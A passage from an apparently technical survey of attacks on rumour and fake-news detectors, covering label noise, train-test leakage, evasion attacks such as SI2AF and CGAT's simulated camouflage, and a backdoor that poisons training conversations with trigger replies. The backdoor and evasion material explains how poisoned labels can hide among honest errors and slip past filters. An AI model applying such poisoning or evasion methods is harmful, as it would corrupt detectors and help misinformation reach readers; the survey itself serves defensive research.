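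A detector trained on labels that come from the publisher can learn to recognise the source, even when almost every label is right. Wu and Hooi found that each source in Twitter16 had its own pattern of spread. For example, the posts taken from one earlier collection are all labelled true, and they spread quickly and drew few reactions. A simple classifier that used only the number of reactions and the time they covered was 56 per cent accurate on Twitter16 events it had not seen in training, compared with 44 per cent for the best of eight published detectors. On PHEME, which comes from a single source, the simple classifier was 27 per cent accurate, about the same as guessing among four equal classes.

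Datasets may also lose posts and links, and papers report different sizes for the same dataset. PHEME has 5,802 posts in the study by Mu, Bontcheva and Aletras, 5,748 in *Epidemiology-informed Network for Robust Rumor Detection* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), and 6,425 in *Backdoor Attack on Propagation-based Rumor Detectors* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2025). Song and colleagues, who studied false replies, used 1,458 of the 1,490 conversations in Twitter15. Some differences reflect different releases or filters, and some may come from deleted posts.

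Reported conversation sizes vary even more. Jin and colleagues give an average of 223 posts per Twitter15 conversation, while *Examining the Limitations of Computational Rumor Detection Models Trained on Static Datasets* (Mu, Song and colleagues, 2023) gives 22 comments. The larger figure probably includes reposts. An attack budget of 20 per cent would allow about 45 added messages by the first count and four by the second.

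### When an attack corrects a mistake

Suppose a dataset labels 100 posts fake, but 10 of them are true, and a detector flags all 100. An attack changes the verdict on 20 posts, including the 10 true ones. The recorded success rate is 20 per cent, but half of those changes corrected the detector's mistakes. Only 10 of the 90 false posts, or 11 per cent, got past the detector.

More generally, suppose that $N$ posts have the label "fake" and $E$ of them are true. If the attack changes $F$ verdicts, $C$ of them on true posts, the success rate on posts that really are false is

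$$\frac{F - C}{N - E}.$$

If the attack had flipped posts at random, about 2 of the 20 flips would have been corrections. The real success rate would then have been 18 out of 90, or 20 per cent, the same as recorded. Wrong labels distort the result only if their frequency differs between the posts that the attack flips and the rest. They are plausibly more common among the flipped posts, because a true post with the wrong label may resemble other true posts, which would make the detector less certain about it.

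Correcting a published success rate therefore requires rechecking the posts whose verdicts changed, because the dataset's overall error rate is not enough. In this example, rechecking those 20 posts would show that 10 successes were genuine. The corrected rate would also depend on how many of the other 80 posts are false, which could be estimated by checking a sample.

### Leakage between training and test posts

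Most experiments split a dataset at random, so posts about the same event end up in both the training set and the test set. A detector can then do well by recognising the event. Twitter15 has 80 posts about the death of the actor Paul Walker, all labelled true, and 78 of them contain his name. After training on some of these, a detector can label the rest correctly from the name alone, but it would probably also accept a false story about him.

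Mu, Bontcheva and Aletras measured this effect by training detectors on the oldest 70 per cent of posts and testing them on the newest 20 per cent. In Twitter16 and Weibo, the two classes come from periods that do not overlap, so the researchers had to split each class by date separately. The table gives the results for BERT. A near-copy is a test post that differs from some training post by two or three words.

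| Dataset | F1, random split | F1, split by date | Near-copies in test set, random split | Near-copies in test set, split by date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter15 | 87.9 | 52.9 | 23% | 2% |
| Twitter16 | 91.5 | 47.2 | 31% | 7% |
| PHEME | 84.8 | 73.7 | 16% | 3% |
| Weibo | 91.2 | 87.5 | 14% | 4% |

These experiments used two classes, so BERT's accuracy on newer Twitter15 and Twitter16 posts was close to chance. Near-copies explain only a small part of the drop. In the random Twitter15 split, BERT classified all 35 near-copies correctly and had an accuracy of 92 per cent. Without them, its accuracy would have been 89 per cent, compared with 57 per cent on the newest posts. Deleting duplicates would therefore leave most of the drop, because posts can share an event and its label without sharing much wording.

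The smaller fall on Weibo doesn't necessarily mean the dataset is better. The dataset's non-rumours all come from the news media, whose style changes less from month to month than the news does. A detector that recognises news organisations would keep working on later posts in this dataset, but it might flag an accurate post by an ordinary user.

Wu and Hooi separated posts by event instead of by date and kept four classes. The best accuracy among their eight detectors fell from 89 to 43 per cent on Twitter15, from 90 to 44 on Twitter16, and from 69 to 43 on a balanced sample of 973 PHEME posts. The smaller fall on PHEME fits its labelling, which is done post by post, so posts about one event can have different labels.

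Replies and account profiles do not solve the problem. In the later study by Mu and colleagues, BiGCN, the two-way tree detector from earlier sections, was 84 per cent accurate on a random split of Twitter15, but 42 per cent accurate when trained on old posts and tested on new ones, and 50 per cent the other way round. Another detector, tested on Weibo, was 93 per cent accurate from replies alone on a random split and 94 per cent on newer posts. But replies to the Weibo rumours often contain words such as "false" and "truth", so the detector may have learned to recognise other people's debunking. Such replies are useful evidence, but they are available only after someone has debunked the claim.

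Wu and Hooi's remedy gives the detector information about the publisher's other posts. It raised accuracy on unseen events by about 19 points on Twitter15 and 21 on Twitter16, but only 3 on PHEME. They attribute the gain to publishers' consistent style and credibility. However, for most Twitter15 publishers, all of their posts in the dataset have the same label, and the compilers drew some classes from particular kinds of account. The detector may therefore have learned something about how the dataset was compiled as well as the publishers' habits.

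Leakage also changes how to interpret the attacks. Song and colleagues used random splits, and adding a single reply lowered the detector's accuracy on Twitter15 by 22 points. Testing BiGCN on new events, without any attack, lowered its accuracy by 42 points. The detectors differ, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that someone spreading a rumour about a new event might often not need an attack. An attack developed on familiar events may also work by disrupting event cues that a new rumour does not have.

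### Few labels and short conversations

Some recent results suggest that graph detectors need few labels. *Graph Neural Networks for Misinformation Detection*, the 2026 comparison of older GNN designs, trained them on 10, 20 and 30 per cent of the training data from seven datasets. On FakeNewsNet, the F1 score was 74.2 with 10 per cent and 79.1 with 30 per cent. The largest drop in F1 on any dataset was about 5 points.

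These figures are weaker evidence than they appear. The paper's headline score is identical to the score with 30 per cent of the data in five of the seven datasets, and to the score with 10 or 20 per cent in the other two. The headline results may therefore be the best of the three reduced settings, in which case the paper does not show how much a full training set would add. The models without graphs did worse, but their scores varied widely. One had an average F1 of 66.4 on FakeNewsNet with a standard deviation of 28.8, so some runs probably failed.

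The graphs in this comparison also link articles with similar wording. They contain no accounts, replies or shares, so the results do not show that a propagation tree can make up for missing labels. What counts as few labels depends on the dataset, since a tenth of FakeNewsNet's training data is about 1,900 articles, more than the whole of Twitter15.

Unlabelled conversations can help when labels are scarce. *Enhancing Rumor Detection Methods with Propagation Structure Infused Language Model* (2025) first trains a language model on many unlabelled conversations so that it learns how posts and replies relate. This raised the accuracy of existing detectors by 1.0 to 3.7 per cent and also helped when very few labelled examples were available.

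A detector can also lack information because the conversation is short. Jiang and colleagues compared two tree-based detectors on conversations of different depths from PHEME and two Weibo collections, and neither was consistently better. One did better on shallow trees, which have few replies to learn from. Deep trees posed a different difficulty because they mixed supporting and opposing replies. Average accuracy over a whole dataset can hide these differences, which matter for new rumours because their trees start shallow.

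Jiang and colleagues' solution is to model how support and denial spread through a conversation. Training it requires a label for each reply's stance, which rumour datasets rarely include, so they had a language model decide whether each reply agreed with the message above it. A reply that disagrees with a denial then counts as support for the original post. Their rule is

$$C(v) = C(\text{parent of } v) \oplus s(v),$$

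where $C$ is 0 for support and 1 for denial, $s(v)$ is 0 if reply $v$ agrees with its parent and 1 if it disagrees, and $\oplus$ gives 1 when exactly one of the two values is 1.

Under this rule, one wrong judgement reverses the label of every reply below it, unless another error reverses it back. If the language model is wrong with probability $e$ each time, independently, the label at depth $d$ is correct with probability

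$$\frac{1 + (1-2e)^d}{2}.$$

With an error rate of 10 per cent, the labels are right for 90 per cent of direct replies, 76 per cent of replies at depth three and 66 per cent of those at depth five. Training uses the proportions of support and denial at each depth instead of individual labels, so some errors cancel out. Jiang and colleagues also weight this part of the training separately because they expect some labels to be wrong. But machine-made labels are still least reliable in the deep conversations that the method is meant to improve.

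### Old posts and new verdicts since 2023

Replacing the old datasets has become harder. In 2023 Twitter, now X, ended free data access for academic researchers. Meta closed CrowdTangle, a tool for following public posts, in 2024, and ended its outside fact-checking programme in the United States in 2025.

Many Twitter datasets contain only post IDs, so researchers must download the posts themselves. Thibault and colleagues had to leave such datasets out of their keyword test because they could not read the claims. Fewer posts can be recovered over time as users delete them and platforms suspend accounts. These losses are unlikely to be random, because suspended accounts probably include many bots and habitual rumour-spreaders. A user-post graph rebuilt today could therefore make coordinated sharing look rarer than it was.

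The loss of fact-checking affects labels more than posts. A new dataset still needs verdicts, and if professional ones are scarcer, compilers will be tempted to infer them from the publisher or ask a language model. Inferring them from the publisher repeats the source problem in Weibo and GossipCop, and using a language model adds errors that may follow the model's own biases. Researchers may also keep using datasets from 2015 and 2016, and their detectors would then learn about events unrelated to new rumours. Independent fact-checkers still publish verdicts, but matching a verdict to a large sample of posts now takes more work.

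### A backdoor in the training data

An attacker can also put wrong labels into a dataset on purpose. Jin and colleagues describe their 2025 attack as the first backdoor against detectors that use propagation trees. The attacker wants two things from the trained detector $f_{\theta_t}$:

$$f_{\theta_t}(m(G; g_t)) = y_t \quad \text{and} \quad f_{\theta_t}(G) = f_{\theta}(G).$$

Here $G$ is a conversation, $m$ adds the trigger replies $g_t$ to it, $y_t$ is the label the attacker wants, and $f_\theta$ is the same detector trained on clean data. The backdoored detector should output the attacker's label when the trigger is present and behave normally when it is absent.

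The attacker does not know the detector's design and cannot alter or delete existing posts. They can add replies to a small share of the training conversations and change those conversations' labels. They also need labelled conversations to train a surrogate. As in the MALCOM tests, the surrogate was trained on the same dataset as the detector.

A small generator, trained against the surrogate, produces trigger replies that resemble the messages above them but push the conversation towards the chosen label. The attacker adds these replies to 5 per cent of the training conversations that have other labels, and changes those conversations' labels to the chosen one. A detector trained on this data learns to associate the replies with that label. On Twitter16, the attacker alters only about 25 of roughly 650 training conversations.

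The table shows the attack's percentage success rate when the attacker later added trigger replies to test conversations. EBGCN, a model related to BiGCN, estimates how reliable each link is.

| Dataset | GCN | GAT | GraphSAGE | BiGCN | EBGCN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter16 | 100 | 68 | 97 | 100 | 100 |
| Twitter15 | 100 | 86 | 96 | 100 | 100 |
| PHEME | 99 | 100 | 100 | 99 | 100 |

Accuracy on unaltered conversations fell by less than 2 points in 13 of the 15 cases and by at most 3.5. When the surrogate had a simpler design than the target, the attack still succeeded at least 96 per cent of the time against BiGCN and 82 per cent against EBGCN. The GAT resisted best on the two Twitter collections. Jin and colleagues suggest that it learns to give little weight to replies at the edge of a conversation, where the triggers are.

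The trigger's content mattered far more than its position. The attack on a GCN still succeeded 95 to 99 per cent of the time when the replies were placed at random, but less than 2 per cent of the time when their content was copied from other messages, presumably because the copied replies had no common pattern for the model to learn.

The success rates need some qualification. On Twitter15 the chosen label was "false rumour", so the rate measures how well an attacker can discredit posts, while the other two measure how well rumours escape detection. The test budget was also large, at 20 per cent of the conversation, or about 50 extra replies in an average Twitter16 conversation and six in PHEME. The triggers are lists of numbers given directly to the detector, and Jin and colleagues leave turning them into sensible sentences to future work.

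It is also unclear how much of the attack's success depends on the poisoned training data. The generator is trained to fool a clean surrogate, so its replies might also fool a clean detector, as in an ordinary evasion attack. The main results include no test of the same replies against an unpoisoned detector. But success rose as the researchers increased the poisoning rate from 1 to 7 per cent, so the planted examples contributed something.

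In *Lurker*, Lin, Xue and colleagues (2025) use a backdoor to help explain and improve a detector's decisions. They plant a spreading pattern typical of rumours in the detector. A high "attack success rate" here means that the detector recognises the pattern, so it is not evidence of a security failure.

### How honest errors hide planted ones

Testing the finished detector on clean data would probably not reveal the backdoor. The GCN's accuracy on Twitter16 fell by 0.25 percentage points, which is less than one extra mistake on average in a test set of about 164 conversations. Changing the random seed could easily have a larger effect.

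Inspecting the training data is more promising, but accidental labelling errors make planted conversations hard to identify. A planted conversation looks like one class and has the label of another, and so does one mislabelled by accident. Suppose an inspector checks all 654 training conversations in Twitter16 and finds every wrong label. If 25 conversations are planted and all the other labels are correct, every wrong label is a sign of the attack. If 5 per cent of the other 629 labels are also wrong, the inspector finds 56 errors, of which 25 are planted. At 10 per cent, only 25 of 88 errors are planted, and a compiler who expects some mistakes has little reason to suspect an attacker.

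Correcting or removing every wrong label would deal with both honest errors and planted labels, but it requires rechecking every claim, and many of these posts are impossible to verify. Automatic filters take less work. A common kind removes examples that the detector keeps getting wrong, on the assumption that their labels are probably mistaken. But a consistent trigger is easy to learn, so the detector may soon fit the planted examples while still getting the honest errors wrong. The filter would then remove the honest errors and leave the backdoor in place.

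Unlike scattered mistakes, planted examples share a pattern. *XGBD* (2023), a method for finding planted graphs, assumes that the defender has the complete training set and can train models on it. The attacks it addresses replace part of a graph with a trigger subgraph. Jin and colleagues instead spread separate replies over the conversation and adapt each one to the message above it, which probably makes the pattern harder to find. They have not yet tested any defence against their attack.

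Event-level labelling makes a search for patterns even harder. One wrong verdict on a Twitter15 event mislabels a group of posts that share keywords, and the group could look planted. A record of who assigned each label, and on what evidence, would help to distinguish mistakes from planted labels. Errors that trace back to one mistaken fact-check are probably accidental, but changed labels with no fact-check behind them deserve a closer look.

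## Adversarial training of graph-based detectors

Adversarial training relies on recorded labels more heavily than ordinary training does, because it applies each label to altered versions of a post as well as to the original. Graph-based detectors are also difficult to train this way because the alterations are whole shares, follows and replies, and there are usually too many combinations to try them all.

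### The min-max objective

Let $G_i$ be post $i$ with the accounts and messages around it, and let $y_i$ be its recorded label. Let $\Delta(G_i)$ be the set of versions an attacker could produce within the budget, including the unaltered one. Adversarial training looks for detector parameters $\theta$ that solve

$$\min_\theta \sum_i \max_{G' \in \Delta(G_i)} \ell\left(f_\theta(G'), y_i\right),$$

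where $\ell$ is the loss. The inner step holds the detector fixed and looks for the permitted change that raises the loss most. The outer step holds that change fixed and adjusts the detector to lower the loss. MANTIS does the same with six rewrites of an article in place of changes to a graph.

Suppose the water post has the label "fake", the detector gives it a fake probability of 0.8, and the attacker may add one share from any of three accounts. These shares would lower the probability to 0.75, 0.7 or 0.4. The inner step picks the last one, which raises the loss from $-\log 0.8 \approx 0.22$ to $-\log 0.4 \approx 0.92$. The outer step then adjusts $\theta$ to raise the probability from 0.4. After that, a share from a different account may raise the loss the most, so training has to alternate between the two steps many times.

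### Searching over edges

The inner step of adversarial training, finding the most damaging change to the input, is harder with graphs than with images. A pixel's brightness can change slightly, and the gradient shows which direction increases the classifier's loss. But an account either shares a post or does not, so an attacker can only add or remove a whole edge. The gradient estimates the effect of a small change in an edge's weight, which may differ from the effect of adding or removing the edge, especially in a GCN, where each new edge changes the weights of existing ones. Edges also interact, so the most damaging pair may not include the most damaging single edge.

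If an attacker has 20 accounts and can add two shares, there are $20 \times 19 / 2 = 190$ possible pairs, and a program can try them all. With the 170 accounts in the 2023 PolitiFact attack and five shares, each post has more than a billion combinations, so researchers use shortcuts. A greedy search adds the best single edge, then the best next one. A relaxed search lets each edge have a strength between 0 and 1, which makes gradients usable.

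A shortcut can miss the worst change. If the search lowers the water post's fake probability to 0.6 when a better search would have reached 0.2, training treats the post as safe, and a later test with the same search will also miss the more damaging change. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, list several defences for image classifiers that seemed to work until stronger attacks broke them. Some had only made the gradients misleading, which kept the attacker's search from finding damaging changes that still existed.

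The same caution applies to *Rumor Detection with a novel graph neural network approach*, which uses a greedy search to compare the effort needed to attack through the graph, through comments and through both. It concludes that patterns of correlation between users are hard to subvert. A greedy search can miss the easiest attack, so subverting these patterns may take less effort than the paper reports.

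### Simulated camouflage in CGAT

Yang, Lyu and colleagues (2020), in *Rumor Detection on Social Media with Graph Structured Adversarial Learning*, trained a rumour detector called CGAT against an attacker that alters the graph. They had in mind cases like the one in 2013, when hijackers used the Associated Press's Twitter account to post a false report of an explosion at the White House, which briefly sent the stock market down. A detector that rates posts from reputable accounts as credible would have rated this report as credible too.

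Their graph has nodes for accounts, posts and comments. Edges join accounts to their posts and comments, to other accounts they follow, and comments to the messages they answer. A "bad" account is one that has posted or forwarded at least one rumour, and all others are "good". The simulated attacker can camouflage a rumour in four ways:

- A bad account follows good accounts or buys followers among them.
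- A bad account forwards ordinary posts.
- A rumour-spreader deletes an opposing comment.
- A good account, hacked or paid, forwards the rumour.

The altered graph is

$$A' = A + C \circ S \circ M,$$

where $A$ records the existing edges and $\circ$ multiplies matrices entry by entry. $C$ is 1 where there is no edge and −1 where there is one, so it turns each change into an addition or a deletion. The mask $M$ is 1 for pairs of nodes that the camouflage rules allow the attacker to change, and 0 for the rest. $S$ gives the strength of each change, from 0 to 1.

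A small attention network computes $S$, and each node's edge strengths add up to 1 across all its permitted partners. If 20 accounts were equally useful to a rumour, each would get an edge of strength 0.05. Yang and colleagues do not round these strengths to whole edges, so the detector may train against many faint links that no real attacker could create. The search is also brief, because the attacker's network takes only one gradient step per batch of posts to raise the loss, and the detector takes one to lower it. The total loss is the detector's loss on the original graph plus a weighted loss on the camouflaged one.

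### Clean accuracy and the role of the mask

The researchers used 3,387 Weibo posts and 5,802 Twitter posts, the latter apparently from PHEME. Their counts of Weibo rumours and non-rumours add up to 3,687, so one of those figures must be wrong. The table gives percentage accuracy on unattacked posts.

| Version of the detector | Weibo | Twitter |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | 88.2 | 85.4 |
| Text and original graph | 91.0 | 86.9 |
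| Trained with a general-purpose graph attack | 91.2 | 87.2 |
| Trained with changes between any two nodes | 91.3 | 87.1 |
| Full CGAT | 94.0 | 89.2 |

The best rival detectors scored 90.3 per cent on Weibo and 85.3 on Twitter. Camouflage training therefore helped on ordinary posts, but Yang and colleagues report no accuracy under attack, so these results don't show whether it made the detector robust. *HAT4RD* (2021), which applies adversarial training to text, likewise reports its main gains as F1 increases of 1.1 to 1.5 per cent on three standard datasets.

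Nearly all of CGAT's gain depends on the mask. Camouflage training added 3.0 points on Weibo and 2.3 on Twitter with the mask, but only 0.3 and 0.2 without it. Yang and colleagues attribute the difference to noise from unrealistic changes. The mask may instead help by leaking information, because the researchers built it from the rumour labels. It allows a post labelled as a rumour to gain links to good accounts, but a non-rumour to gain links only to bad ones. If the mask covered test posts, the camouflaged graph contained information about their labels. Yang and colleagues do not say whether it covered them, or which of the detector's two outputs, one for each graph, is the final prediction.

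### CGAT under attack

Evidence of CGAT's robustness comes from a later study, the 2023 AdRumor-RL tests by Lyu and colleagues, in which CGAT is the detector "trained to resist attacks". Some of these researchers also helped design CGAT. Their attack learned from CGAT's scores, so it could adapt to any changes the training had made.

On Weibo, CGAT did worse than the five detectors without adversarial training. The attack reduced $J$, which measures how high the target rumours rank, by 18 per cent for CGAT and 14 per cent for an ordinary GCN. On Pheme, CGAT did best, with a reduction of 2 per cent against 6 for the GCN. The graph and the permitted changes differed slightly from those in CGAT's own training, and $J$ does not measure how many rumours escape detection. Still, a working defence should not leave a detector more exposed than undefended ones, as seems to have happened on Weibo.

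### Communities and three attack types in SI2AF

SI2AF, the 2025 attack by Zeng and colleagues, divides a user-post graph into communities of accounts and posts that often appear together, then concentrates its search on the target post's community. This narrows the search to the posts most likely to affect the target.

To find communities, SI2AF minimises structural entropy, which measures how many bits it takes to describe a random walk along the edges, given a way of grouping the nodes. A group $\alpha$ contributes

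$$-\frac{g_\alpha}{V}\log_2\frac{V_\alpha}{V_{\text{parent}}}.$$

Here $g_\alpha$ is the total weight of edges leaving group $\alpha$, and $V_\alpha$ is the sum of its nodes' connections. $V$ is the same sum for the whole graph, and $V_{\text{parent}}$ is the sum for the larger group that contains $\alpha$. An edge weighs more if the post resembles what the account has posted before.

A graph of ten equal edges has $V = 20$. If it is split into two groups with $V_\alpha = 10$ each and two edges cross between them, each group contributes $-(2/20)\log_2(10/20) = 0.1$ bits, for a total of 0.2. If six edges cross, the total is 0.6. The terms for individual nodes are the same in both cases, so the method selects the split with fewer crossings. It repeats this at several levels to produce nested groups.

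Like the 2023 attack, SI2AF uses three learning programs to control bots, cyborgs and crowd workers, but it assigns accounts to these roles by an entropy-based measure of influence instead of by number of shares. In both attacks, a new share can be direct (of the target post) or indirect (of real news), but in SI2AF the real news must come from the target's community. SI2AF adds a third type, the feedback attack, which shares other fake posts in the community.

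Feedback attacks rely on a reward. The 2023 attack received +1 or −1, depending only on how the detector classified the target. SI2AF receives 1 if the detector misclassifies the target, and otherwise the proportion of other fake posts in the community that the detector misclassifies. If the detector catches the target but misses 4 of 10 related fakes, the reward is 0.4, which gives the program more information than a plain failure would. This scheme could also reward shares that help only the other posts.

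Zeng and colleagues attacked five detectors, including GCAN, which combines a graph network with attention. Each cell lists the percentage success rates of random shares, the best earlier attack and SI2AF, in that order.

| Target posts | GAT | GCN | GraphSAGE | BiGCN | GCAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PolitiFact, fake | 14 / 35 / 41 | 9 / 28 / 31 | 13 / 36 / 41 | 10 / 21 / 28 | 9 / 27 / 34 |
| PolitiFact, real | 11 / 47 / 69 | 36 / 45 / 56 | 15 / 37 / 49 | 16 / 41 / 45 | 5 / 16 / 19 |
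| GossipCop, fake | 18 / 80 / 90 | 25 / 78 / 87 | 15 / 20 / 21 | 17 / 49 / 60 | 33 / 78 / 88 |
| GossipCop, real | 8 / 29 / 32 | 17 / 45 / 52 | 14 / 39 / 42 | 15 / 44 / 47 | 26 / 43 / 46 |

SI2AF came first in all twenty tests. Its reported average improvement of 16.71 per cent is relative to the best earlier attack, and its lead averages 7 percentage points. PolitiFact has only 62 targets, fake and real together, so a 6-point lead there amounts to at most four posts.

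The benefit of combining attack types varied by detector. On fake GossipCop posts, direct attacks alone fooled the GAT 85 per cent of the time, and the full method 90 per cent. Against BiGCN, direct attacks alone succeeded 28 per cent of the time and the full method 60 per cent, but adding just one of the other two types raised the rate only to 31 or 34 per cent.

SI2AF also lost less of its effectiveness on popular posts than the 2023 attack did. Against GraphSAGE on PolitiFact, SI2AF's success rate fell from 44 per cent on fake posts with fewer than ten shares to 35 per cent on those with a hundred or more, while the 2023 attack's fell from 38 to 24 per cent. Averaging limits the effect of a few new sharers on a popular post, but SI2AF can also act on the posts around it.

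### What the 41.54 per cent measures

Zeng and colleagues then used the attack for adversarial training. They ran the trained attack on the target posts, added all its shares to the graph, and refined each detector on the modified graph using the original labels. They report that this "enhances GNN-based detection robustness by 41.54% on average".

This figure is the average reduction in how far attacks lower the predicted probability that a fake post is fake, not a gain in accuracy or a fall in the attacks' success rate. Suppose an attack used to lower that probability from 0.90 to 0.20, a drop of 0.70. A reduction of 41.54 per cent would make the drop 0.41 and leave the probability at 0.49. With a threshold of 0.5, the detector would still accept the post as genuine.

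The accompanying table describes the refined detectors, as the text makes clear, although its caption mentions only detectors "before and after attacks". The values appear to be average fake probabilities on fake GossipCop posts, because the text gives the table's lowest value, 53.7 per cent, as the lowest average probability.

| Attack on the refined detector | GAT | GCN | GraphSAGE | BiGCN | GCAN |
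|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.1 | 90.4 | 91.8 | 83.9 | 87.3 |
| SGA | 76.3 | 64.1 | 75.4 | 62.8 | 71.6 |
| GAFSI | 72.9 | 68.3 | 65.3 | 65.1 | 60.7 |
| 2023 attack | 63.0 | 68.4 | 70.9 | 61.4 | 58.2 |
| SI2AF | 56.4 | 60.5 | 61.8 | 53.7 | 56.2 |

The "before" row therefore refers to results before the attack, not before refinement. The paper shows the unrefined detectors' probabilities only in a bar chart, so readers cannot recalculate the 41.54 per cent. It also gives no success rates for the refined detectors, and they could miss many fake posts even with an average probability above 50 per cent. If a detector gave 60 per cent of fake posts a probability of 0.90 and the rest 0.05, the average would be 56 per cent, but it would miss four in ten.

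Zeng and colleagues also do not describe retraining any attacker after the refinement. The detector learns in a single pass from edges supplied by a finished attack. They mention no separate set of attacked posts for testing, and the training loss in the paper covers every post in the graph, so the refined detectors may have learned the labels of the posts used to test them. The smaller drops under SGA and GAFSI do not settle whether this happened, since those attacks were usually weaker to begin with.

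### Tests with an attacker that adapts

A stricter test would keep some posts out of both attack and defence training, preferably posts about separate events. The tester would freeze the refined detector, train a new attack against it from scratch and count how many correct verdicts the attack overturned. This should reveal a defence that works only against the old attack. The result would still depend on how well the new attack searches, so several different attacks are better than one.

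When the budget of shares is small, a tester can check every case instead of searching for an attack. Twenty accounts and up to two shares give 190 pairs, 20 single shares and the unaltered post, for a total of 211 versions. Checking them all for 62 posts takes about 13,000 runs of the detector. If the verdict on a post is the same for every version, no choice of shares by those accounts within that budget can change it. Rice and colleagues describe mathematical methods, called certificates, that give similar guarantees for image classifiers without trying every case, though they do not always work for large networks. A complete check of direct shares does not cover indirect attacks, in which the accounts share something else.

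### One wrong label on 190 versions

Suppose a dataset wrongly labels the water company's accurate notice as fake. Ordinary training pushes the detector to call that one post fake, while adversarial training, with 20 possible accounts and two new edges, pushes it to call all 190 versions fake. Although each step trains only on the worst version found, the inner maximum is small only when the loss on every version is small.

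Training on the worst version of each post makes a wrong label more harmful. When the recorded label is "fake", the worst version is the one that looks most genuine, so the inner step adds the two accounts with the best records. The outer step then teaches the detector that a post shared by those accounts can still be fake. This is useful when the post is a camouflaged rumour, but it misleads the detector when the post is an accurate notice labelled "fake" by mistake.

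Adversarial training can also make it impossible to fit both a wrong label and a correct one. Suppose two accurate posts have the same text and the same sharers, except that two more accounts shared the second, and one of the posts is wrongly labelled fake. Without an attacker, a detector could fit both labels because the two graphs differ. If an attacker can add those two accounts to the first post, its graph becomes identical to the second post's, and no detector can classify the same graph as both real and fake. The loss must therefore be high on at least one of the posts.

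In CGAT, a wrong label also changes which attacks are permitted. If an accurate post is labelled "rumour", everyone who forwarded it counts as a bad account. The Weibo data has more than a million accounts for 3,387 posts, or over 300 per post, so one wrong label could mislabel hundreds of ordinary users.

### How many examples robust learning needs

Even with perfect labels, robust learning may need more of them. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, proved this for an idealised problem. Each example has $d$ features, and each feature is a weak signal of the class buried in random noise. Under their assumptions, a single labelled example is enough to train a classifier with an error of at most 1 per cent. If an attacker can shift every feature by up to $\varepsilon$, any learning method needs at least about

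$$\frac{\varepsilon^2\sqrt{d}}{\log d}$$

examples, up to a constant factor. With fewer, its expected error under attack is close to one half.

A numerical example shows why. Suppose there are 10,000 features, each with a mean of +1 in one class and −1 in the other, and noise with a standard deviation of 5. A classifier can use one training example as its weights. On a new example from the positive class, the weighted sum averages about 10,000, far enough above zero that errors are very rare. But the weights are mostly noise, with an average absolute value of about 4. An attacker who shifts every feature by 0.25 in the harmful direction lowers the sum by $10{,}000 \times 4 \times 0.25 = 10{,}000$, which cancels the signal. If the weights are instead an average of 100 training examples, most of the noise averages out and their average absolute value falls to about 1, so the attacker needs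 a shift of about 1 to cancel the signal.

The theorem is about that idealised problem, but Schmidt and colleagues found a similar pattern in images. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, an adversarially trained network classified 87 per cent of normal test images correctly but only 47 per cent of attacked ones, even though it had fitted the attacked training images almost perfectly. On SVHN, a set of more than 600,000 house-number images, accuracy on normal images stopped improving after far fewer training examples than accuracy on attacked images did.

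The size of the gap depends on the data. Schmidt and colleagues also studied features that take only the values +1 and −1. Rounding each feature to the nearer value cancels any shift smaller than 1, so one example is again enough. A rounding layer greatly reduced the data needed on MNIST, whose handwritten digits are nearly black and white, but made no real difference on CIFAR-10. The survey *It Is All About Data* (2023) also reports that the number of samples needed for robustness depends on the data distribution.

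It is hard to say which case rumour data fits. Edges are already either 0 or 1, so rounding cannot undo a fake share, which changes an edge from 0 to 1. Once a GNN has averaged a post's neighbours, that one share can slightly shift many numbers in the post's vector, which is closer to the case that needs more data. PolitiFact has 581 labelled posts and Twitter15 has 1,490. These are far too few if the gap for rumours is similar to the one for photographs, but neither the theorem nor the image tests can show that it is.

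### Robust overfitting

A detector trained on few examples can learn to resist attacks on its training posts but not on new ones. Rice and colleagues call this robust overfitting. On CIFAR-10, their network's error on attacked test images fell to 43.2 per cent partway through training, then rose to 51.4 per cent by the end, while its loss on attacked training images kept falling. On ImageNet, a much larger set of photographs, the error rose from 62.7 to 85.5 per cent against one type of attack.

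Ordinary image networks usually tolerate long training, so developers often continue until the training loss is close to zero. In adversarial training, continuing that long makes the network less robust. Rice and colleagues found that stopping early made the basic method about as robust as a newer one, TRADES, whose reported error of 43.4 per cent also came from an early stop. No other single remedy clearly beat early stopping. But they used the test set to choose when to stop, so their best figures are slightly optimistic.

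For a rumour detector, early stopping requires a separate set of attacked posts with reliable labels. If that set were a tenth of PolitiFact, it would contain 58 posts. One post would then change the measured accuracy by 1.7 points, so the choice of when to stop may depend largely on chance. Wrong labels in the set would also favour a detector that had learned the wrong verdicts. The detectors in the AdRumor-RL tests had largely memorised their training posts even without adversarial training, which suggests that robust overfitting is a risk for rumour detectors too. Neither the CGAT paper nor the paper by Zeng and colleagues plots accuracy under attack over the course of training, which would show whether robust overfitting occurs.

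### Label noise as a cause of vulnerability

Wrong labels can make a detector more vulnerable to attack even without adversarial training. A large network can memorise a mislabelled example by predicting the wrong label in a small region around it. Few ordinary test examples fall in that region, so clean accuracy hardly changes. This is known as benign overfitting. But an attacker can move a nearby example into the region so that the detector misclassifies it.

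If 5 per cent of labels are wrong at random and an attacker can move a post close to any of $k$ training examples, the chance that at least one of those examples is mislabelled is $1 - 0.95^k$. This is 5 per cent for one example, 40 per cent for ten and 92 per cent for fifty. If the detector memorises all its training data, more data with the same error rate therefore gives the attacker more mislabelled examples to exploit. *A law of adversarial risk, interpolation, and label noise* (2022) similarly proves that, once the sample is large enough, label noise guarantees vulnerability in a model that fits its training data perfectly. *The Surprising Harmfulness of Benign Overfitting for Adversarial Robustness* (2024) reaches a similar conclusion for problems in which the correct answer is stable under attack.

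Sanyal, Dokania and colleagues (2020), in *How benign is benign overfitting?*, support the idea with both theory and experiments. They found mislabelled images in MNIST and CIFAR, some of which adversarially trained networks failed to fit. The conflict between overlapping versions may be part of the reason. Adversarial training can therefore resist some wrong labels as well as spread others, and a high training loss may indicate that a label needs checking. But they also found that removing noisy labels was not enough to make a network robust, because vulnerability had other causes, including how the network represents its input.

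In the experiments in *A law of adversarial risk, interpolation, and label noise*, human labelling mistakes harmed robustness less than uniformly random label noise did. Rumour datasets have another pattern of error. When a whole event in Twitter15 has the wrong verdict, the wrong labels form a cluster instead of being scattered among correct ones. Posts about other events may have no wrong labels nearby, but a detector is unlikely to classify the affected event correctly.

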